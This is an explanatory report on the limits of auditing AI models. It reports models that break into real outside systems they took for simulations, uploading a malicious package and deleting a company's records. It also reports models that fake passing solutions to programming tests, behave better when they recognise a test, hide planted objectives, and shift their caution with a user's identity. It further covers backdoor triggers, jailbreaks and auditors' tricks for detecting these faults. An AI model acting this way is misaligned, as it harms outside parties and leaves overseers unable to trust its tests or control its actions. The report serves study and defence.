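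The auditor runs m tests on inputs drawn at random from a test set. The trigger appears in at most a share ε of the test inputs and at least a share δ of the inputs in real use. Srivastava measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses L for the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. The auditor must estimate the average harm in real use. Whatever method of estimation they choose, their expected error for either the safe model or the unsafe one will be at least:

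(δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The second part of the formula is the probability that none of the tests contains the trigger, in which case the two models give identical results. The first part comes from the difference in harm between the models, which is at least δL. An auditor who cannot tell the models apart will make an estimate closer to the wrong model's harm at least half the time, and will then be off by at least half the difference. The average error is therefore at least a quarter of the difference, which is at least δL/4.

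Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 test inputs (ε = 0.00001) and one of every ten inputs in use (δ = 0.1). The auditor runs 10,000 tests, and the trigger turns a harmless answer into a maximally harmful one (L = 1). The probability that no test contains the trigger is about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.1 ÷ 4 × 0.905, or about 0.023.

An error of 2.3 percentage points is large compared with the upper limit of 0.03 percent that the rule of three would give this auditor after 10,000 clean tests. The unsafe model would cause harm in 10 percent of uses, yet it has about a 90 percent chance of passing every test. The rule's arithmetic is correct, but the limit applies to the test inputs rather than to actual use.

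More tests help if the trigger appears in the test set at all. Srivastava shows that if a share ε of test inputs contain the trigger, an auditor needs about ln(1 ÷ η) ÷ ε tests to reduce the probability of missing it to η. A 95 percent chance of finding a trigger that appears in one test input in 1,000 therefore requires 2,996 tests. The trigger in the example requires about 300,000. At 95 percent, the formula matches the rule of three, since ln 20 is about 3.

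A real auditor would also follow up on suspicious answers and not only draw inputs at random. Srivastava gives a second bound for auditors who choose each query in the light of earlier answers:

(εL ÷ 4) × (1 − mε)

To prove this, Srivastava scatters the trigger over the possible inputs by a rule that leaves no pattern to follow, so a carefully chosen query is no more likely to find it than a random one. But a trigger scattered this way is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, and with the numbers above, the minimum error is only about 0.000002. The result therefore doesn't show that a resourceful auditor will badly underestimate the harm.

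A third result shows that even a resourceful auditor can miss a large error, but it requires something like sabotage. It uses a trapdoor function, a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The model misbehaves only when an input contains two numbers that match under this function. Someone with the key can produce a matching pair every time, while an auditor without it has almost no chance of finding one, even with a very large number of queries. The proof depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and the auditor must have no way of running the function themselves. An ordinary training fault is unlikely to be this hard to find.

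These are worst-case results, and Srivastava acknowledges that they do not imply typical models contain such triggers. In the car example, an auditor who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. The first bound matters most when nobody has thought of the condition, or when the auditor has to use a test set that someone else prepared.

Srivastava also offers a more hopeful theorem, in which an auditor with white-box access uses a probe to detect from the model's internal activity whether the trigger is active. The number of samples needed depends on the quality of the probe and the accuracy the auditor wants, and no longer on how rare the trigger is in testing. But the theorem assumes that the probe is better than chance, that the auditor knows its error rates and that they have samples from real use, which are hard to get before release. The proof is also flawed, because its correction for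 the probe's mistakes works when inputs with and without the trigger are equally common but fails when the trigger is rare. The exact number of samples it gives is therefore unreliable.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The rule of three treats every test as a pass or a fail, which loses information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that is refused once may get a harmful answer on the hundredth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". They use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger one.

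The method resembles predicting a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. The researchers first measure the elicitation probability p of every test query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line:

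ln(1 ÷ n) = a × (score that one query in n exceeds) + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. For example, it can use 1,000 queries to estimate the elicitation probability of the worst query in 100,000, even though the test probably contained no query that bad.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, that figure was 72 percent. Some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average absolute error stayed below 0.02.

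Of the forecasts, 34 percent were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores and not just the highest followed a bell curve, forecast too low 72 percent of the time. The researchers also forecast whether a model given different instructions about its role would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, answers to such questions may not reflect how the model would act in a real task.

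An auditor could use this method to learn about failures 100 times too rare to appear in the test, which the rule of three would seem to rule out. But the method assumes that the worst queries follow the same line as the merely bad ones. That assumption would fail for Srivastava's triggers, because an input that almost matches the trigger is no more likely to cause harm than any other, so there would be no rising line to extend. The line also rests on only ten points, so a different sample of queries can change its slope.

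The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they did not check this. They also drew the small test and the large one from the same source, so they measured the effect of scale without any shift in the distribution of queries. That distribution shifts in real use, because attackers change their queries when the first ones fail and ordinary users find new uses for a product.

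### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

OpenAI has tried to address distribution shift directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools, and the rate of each became the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers tested the forecasts by running the same grader on real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

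They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. For one, they used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the other, they assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. In the narrower set of 13 cases where it could be compared with Challenging Prompts, the simulation was right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7.

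Predicting the actual rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. It beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did well when rates changed a lot, winning 8 of 11 such categories, and badly when they changed little, winning 3 of 9. Some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how uneven it was:

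| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation's forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming no change from the previous model would have been much closer. But the simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which an auditor who looked only at the previous model would have missed.

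A forecast is useful to an auditor only if it comes before the release. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. These did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before they had looked at the results. The new forecasts did significantly better than Challenging Prompts, but the researchers later found mistakes in their figures for both alternatives. Correcting the mistakes narrowed the advantage, and they no longer treat it as a confirmed result.

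To find the sources of error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The rates of misbehaviour should have matched those in real use, but some were far off, so the fault lay in the simulated environment rather than the choice of old conversations. Without this problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate replies, and they have since fixed it.

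Tools present a more lasting difficulty, because an agent may read files, run programs and send messages, and nobody can safely let an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code and a record of past tool responses. They then used a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. When the imitating model had all these aids, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would, compared with 11.6 percent without them. They tested this on the coding work of OpenAI's own staff, for which they had unusually complete records.

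The forecast also depends on which conversations are sampled. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. The study left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and software developers' direct use of the models, so a low forecast gives little assurance to a hospital or bank that builds its own product on the model.

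Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat test correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 percent of the time, only modestly better than chance. An auditor could run this test with black-box access. For misbehaviours such as deception, the grader did somewhat worse without the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see, but the difference was not statistically significant.

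All these comparisons depend on the grader. The same grader assessed both the simulated and the real replies, so any kind of misbehaviour it cannot detect would be missing from both the forecast and the result, and the forecast would look accurate. The researchers had checked their graders beforehand, but they acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model's reasoning revealing its intentions.

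Testing still cannot rule out very rare failures. The researchers also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By their calculation, this rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about 0.003 percent of replies, provided that their search detects every kind that appears at least ten times. At that rate, a product that gives a billion replies a day could still produce nearly 30,000 cases a day. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Testers can sample riskier conversations more heavily and correct the results for this, but only if they can tell which conversations are riskier. Even then, if a new model can do things that its predecessor could not, people will ask it for them, and the old conversations won't include those requests.

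## What does an auditor gain by looking inside the model?

An auditor who could read a model's internal workings would not have to wait for a rare failure to turn up in a test. White-box access, which lets auditors inspect those workings, therefore seems to overcome the limits of testing, and Srivastava's more hopeful theorem depended on it. Developers are reluctant to grant it because it could expose trade secrets. Whether auditors should insist on it depends on what they are looking for and whether anyone can interpret what they would see.

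### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave five reasons not to rely on inputs and outputs alone. The first is that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A black-box auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and such guesses tend to miss unusual failures, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour).

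With the weights, an auditor can calculate a gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would move the output. The auditor can then follow the gradient towards a failure instead of searching blindly. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them this way on a model with public weights, then found that they also worked on the closed models. Many of these prompts look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to type one. Auditors can also interfere with a model's internal activity directly, without finding a prompt that has the same effect. A model that behaves well under this interference has passed a harder test, though the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite for this comes from image models.

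Black-box auditors also cannot examine the parts of a product separately. If a company puts a filter on top of its model, an auditor who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether the model is safe or the filter is hiding its faults.

Black-box results can mislead as well, because they depend on the questions the auditor chose. A developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. By talking to it, an auditor can only collect examples in which it does or doesn't pander. But if no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's internal activity, the auditor would have much better evidence that the model cannot pander in this way. The logic is sound, but a capable chatbot almost certainly keeps track of what its user has just said,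 so the test would rarely produce that evidence.

Auditors who can't see inside a model can try to explain its decisions by varying the inputs, but these methods often misidentify the cause. The reasons a language model gives for an answer also tend not to match how it reached that answer. A developer who knows only which prompts failed can train the model on those prompts, but this may not fix the fault. Researchers have almost entirely undone language models' safety training by fine-tuning them (training them further) on a small number of harmful examples, so an auditor with permission to fine-tune a model can find out whether its developer removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

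Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and internal test results. Knowing what the company has already tested helps an auditor choose different tests, and training data can reveal a problem directly, as when researchers found child-abuse material in widely used datasets. To prevent leaks, auditors could run analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential records.

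### A reply from practice

*Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on Cathy O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, rejects all five arguments. O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms for businesses and regulators, uses all the historical data she can get instead of guessing at inputs, because that data shows how a system treated real people. She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and the people who will fix it should find out where. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find faults, or to find only the fixable ones.

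On misleading results, O'Neil replied that an auditor doesn't need to care about a system's reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. She considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and would rather test whether an algorithm is harming anyone.

O'Neil mentions a health-care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. The example supports her case because researchers found the fault without seeing inside the software, but they did need patients' medical records. O'Neil's audits also depend on data that companies supply, sometimes because a regulator requires it, and Casper and colleagues would count much of that as outside-the-box access. An auditor who could only query a system would be in a weaker position than O'Neil.

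The two sides mostly have different audits in mind. O'Neil checks whether a specific use of a system causes a specific harm, such as whether a hiring tool disadvantages women. Next year's applicants will probably resemble last year's, so a system that has consistently passed her tests will probably keep passing. Casper and colleagues want to find unknown faults in general-purpose models. Before a model's release, there is no record of how it has treated people, and afterwards users keep finding new uses for it, so nobody can be sure that the tests cover what matters. The two sides do disagree about whether studying a model's reasoning is worthwhile. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are imperfect but expect these methods to support stronger assurances than testing can.

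### What access, queries and computing power each buy

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of access in three simulated audits. Their auditor was a "probe", a small neural network that they trained to perform the audit from the evidence it received. They varied the probe's level of access to the model, the number of queries it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing capacity. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence in that answer, and then the activity of the model's internal layers, one at a time, from the output back towards the input.

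In the first audit, the probe estimated a fairness gap:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and compared the probe's estimates with the true values. Using a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs and the main difficulty is estimating two averages accurately, so O'Neil is right about this kind of audit.

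Detecting falsified answers was very different. Here the auditor asks a developer to run the model on a particular input, but the developer secretly runs it on a similar input that gets the opposite answer. A lender might do this to report an approval for someone its model would reject. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Black-box probes, which saw only the model's answers, scored 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of their size or how many queries they used. On average, access to the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08, the layer nearest the output by another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The total was about 0.69, which is still far from reliable. The developer in the experiment handed over genuine internal activity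 from the swapped input. A more determined cheat could try to fake that too, although it would be harder.

For the third audit, the researchers used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had received such instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Its average AUROC depended on both access and the number of transcripts available for training:

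| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A hundred transcripts plus one internal layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts alone, and the best results needed both the larger set and internal access. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore give an auditor most of what this task requires by providing access to that layer rather than the whole model.

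The value of access also varied between models. Using only the text of replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, rather than access alone. Their exact figures will not carry over to other audits. The models in the first two audits were tiny, with five inputs, and an auditor with a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

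### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The lie detectors did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tried them on kinds of lie absent from their training data. In one test, models denied knowing an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions. In the third, they claimed the opposite of their established self-description. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from and 0.67 on the new kinds. On answers changed under pressure, they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance.

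More resources did not solve this and sometimes made it worse. When the probe had access to internal layers, adding transcripts of the familiar kind of lie lowered its average score on the new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028. Detectors that used the model's confidence but none of its layers did best on answers that changed under pressure. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to recognise the effect of being told to lie, rather than lying itself. On Llama, performance fell least for the false self-descriptions, where the models could also be under instructions to lie.

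An AUROC of 0.99 does not mean that such a detector catches 99 percent of lies, and the figure applies only to lies like those in the training data. A model that begins to deceive its users without being instructed to may not resemble one that is following instructions to deceive, and the auditor has no labelled examples of uninstructed deception to train a detector on.

This gives less reason to hope that a detector will reveal unknown faults simply because it has access to the model's internals. It doesn't refute all of Casper and colleagues' case, because Goyal and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks or fine-tuning. The fault was also named in advance in all three of Goyal and colleagues' audits.

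### The search for a hidden objective

Auditing games come closer to a search for unknown faults. Researchers plant a fault in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the "reward model", the program that rates a language model's answers during training.

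*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the target acquired this motive. Researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour.

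*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed had only black-box access. This is weaker evidence for white-box audits than it is often taken to be, because only one team failed and the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights.

Later work suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the motive 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which try to make a model's internal activity understandable, were both key to success. However, the researchers had also used this problem while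 developing the agents, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

One of those tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many components that ideally each correspond to a recognisable concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, but failed with one whose training data lacked the fake Oxford documents. The tool may therefore have worked largely as an indirect way to search the target's data for incriminating text.

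They built a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, to avoid this dependence. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The "verbaliser" turns an activation, a list of numbers recording the model's internal state at one point, into a short passage of English. The "reconstructor" then tries to rebuild the numbers from the English alone. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training adjusts both copies to reduce the average value of:

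‖h − ĥ‖²

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the same game, agents with this tool found the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the tool found it less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and read an English explanation that connected the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

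This is progress, because a faulty model's training data might not include a document that explains the fault. But the researchers had help that an auditor would lack. They examined a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. The agents also missed the motive at least 85 percent of the time, so an auditor who used this tool once and found nothing would have learned very little.

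Simple document searches sometimes did better than either tool. Agents that could search only the early training data found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault arose late in training and searched the later data.

### Tests on more than one model

A tool that works on one planted fault may not work on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 test models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to programming problems. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to disclose it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

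With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools, which all worked from outside the model, had success rates of 51.6 to 58.0 percent. They used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts that asked the target to continue a piece of text, write the user's side of a conversation or finish an answer that the auditor had begun.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. A method meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3 percent across all the models, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

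Sometimes a tool found the right clue but the investigator failed to use it. One model faked its solutions to programming problems by writing in the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder picked up concepts about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable agent or a human expert might have followed the clue.

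Other researchers have also found that the benefits vary. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor searched for planted biases in clinical test models. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but one, which altered the model's internal activity, made the auditor less successful at finding age bias.

Planted faults may also be unusually easy to see. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, including false beliefs about baking cakes and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that all versions showed each quirk about equally often. How well white-box tools worked still varied widely with the method. The tools often did worse when the quirk was built into the model's ordinary training instead of added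 afterwards, and much worse when the model had learned it by imitating another model. Faults that arise by accident come from ordinary training, so the usual tests probably make the tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether success in these games carries over to natural faults.

### Why a readable explanation may not be true

Even when a tool produces a clear account of what a model is doing, an auditor needs some way to check it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training of these tools rewards an explanation if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, whether or not the explanation is true. They imagine an explanation that says an internal state becomes active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding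 to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to identify the state, the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. An auditor can catch that kind of mistake by rereading the text, but has no comparable way to check an explanation of the model's reasoning. The researchers advise users to look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and to confirm what they find by other means.

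A better check is to change the internal state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers had identified an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If they had misread the feature, the swap would probably not have produced this answer. But experiments like this take a lot of human work for each prompt, so auditors can run them on only a tiny fraction of the billions of prompts a popular model answers.

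Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar checks on their own tool. Its explanations suggested that a model writing a couplet was planning to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's internal state. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the state influences the output, but not that the English explanation correctly describes what the state is for. The state might respond in the same way whether it represented a belief, an instruction or only a leaning towards certain words.

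This objection matters less when investigators use an explanation only to decide where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The explanations suggested that the model had become convinced that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Nobody had planted that fault, and the data confirmed the diagnosis. O'Neil would call this engineering rather than auditing, but an auditor could use the same method to find a fault that no test had been designed to detect.

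In an auditing game, researchers can confirm a finding because they planted the secret objective themselves. An auditor who suspects that a real model has a secret objective may have no way to confirm it. For now, auditors can use a model's internals to find leads that they then check in other ways. Finding nothing suspicious is much less useful, because a tool that misses a motive researchers planted can hardly rule out one that arose unintentionally.

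### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues built different depths of access into the four AI Assurance Levels they proposed in January 2026. The costs in this table are their own loose estimates:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out | $300,000–600,000 |
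| 2: moderate | Months or more | Some access to internals, samples of training data, and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Full white-box access, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, and unknown weaknesses in the best safety methods | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

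They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses. Neither step requires anyone to understand what the model's internal activity means.

Brundage and colleagues thought that the two highest levels, which were not yet feasible, might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively, but only if large investments began soon. Some of the obstacles are engineering and funding problems, such as keeping reliable records of every training run. The third level also requires comprehensive interpretability research on the company's models, which a company cannot supply just by giving auditors access. The AuditBench results suggest that auditors with full white-box access today would often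 do better with a good set of prompts.

The higher levels are designed mainly to stop a company from deceiving its auditors. At the fourth level, auditors should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs. But an honest company could open everything to inspection and still pass the audit with a serious fault in its model, if neither its staff nor the auditors had thought to look for it.

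## What if the model or the company acts differently for the auditor?

An auditor who tests a model has to assume that it would behave the same way for anyone else. That assumption may be wrong if the model can detect the test or identify the auditor. Auditors also depend on the company to show them a fair selection of its records and to let them publish their findings, and the company may have good commercial reasons to do neither.

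### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or tendency to assume, that someone is testing it. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which leading models distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did. The models used clues such as formatting, web pages and familiar benchmarks, but they overestimated how often they were being tested.

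This matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. If r is the share of tests that it recognises, a its failure rate on those and b its failure rate on the rest, then:

failure rate in testing = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of tests and never misbehaves on those, but otherwise misbehaves once in 1,000 queries. It will misbehave on average once in 100,000 tests, so an auditor who runs 10,000 will probably never see it happen. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, it will misbehave 100 times as often in real use as in tests. This is a kind of distribution shift that is hard to correct, because an auditor whose tests are recognisable can only try to make them look more like real use.

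A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so auditors need to know whether recognition has any effect. Developers have started to measure this. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged, in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the model often understood when it was in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in an automated audit this later model commented on being in a test about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6 had. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them, and less to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

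Counting a model's comments about being tested misses any awareness that it doesn't express. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic also searched the model's internal activity for signs that it recognized a test without saying so, and studied the effect of suppressing that recognition. An outside auditor would need white-box access to repeat this.

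Models can also sometimes detect auditors' tricks. One trick, which did well in the AuditBench experiments, is to write the start of a model's answer and let the model continue. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9 to 35 percent of such insertions that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models often drifted back towards their usual answers without mentioning that someone else had written the opening. In an exercise the institute published in December 2025, auditors could not reliably distinguish models that were hiding their abilities from ordinary ones.

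### Models that recognise the user

Some products identify the user to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the user's account e-mail address in the model's input. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published a study in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity.

The study used 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI (many of them safety researchers), invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline harmful requests. The user's identity had no bearing on any of these.

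The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, the well-known AI people made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. Claude also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. The invented colleagues had weaker effects in the same direction, so an auditor doesn't have to be famous to affect the results.

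Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude was suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 percentage points less often when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more often when they seemed to come from Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry. Two auditors could therefore run the same test from different accounts and disagree about how cautious the model is.

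Zhong and colleagues then presented the user as Askell to 24 models from several developers. Twenty-two models were less confident in their own predicted behaviour than they were with an ordinary user, and the change was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their visible reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 percent. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 percent, although their behaviour still changed, so an auditor who relied on reading their reasoning would probably have missed the effect. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, mentioning the user in 63 percent of cases.

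None of this shows that models hide faults from auditors. Lower confidence and harsher marking are not obviously better behaviour, and the researchers found no clear harm in these tasks. An auditor can also avoid this particular effect by testing under several ordinary names. But many tests already use invented people and companies, and those tests would miss any behaviour that a model shows only towards real and powerful ones.

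One response is to watch models in real use. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors must sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objects that sampling real conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model partly answers both, since the user's messages are genuine and the model has not yet been released, but it doesn't help with new uses.

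### Models that treat real systems as a test

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository people use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real, but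 it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points.

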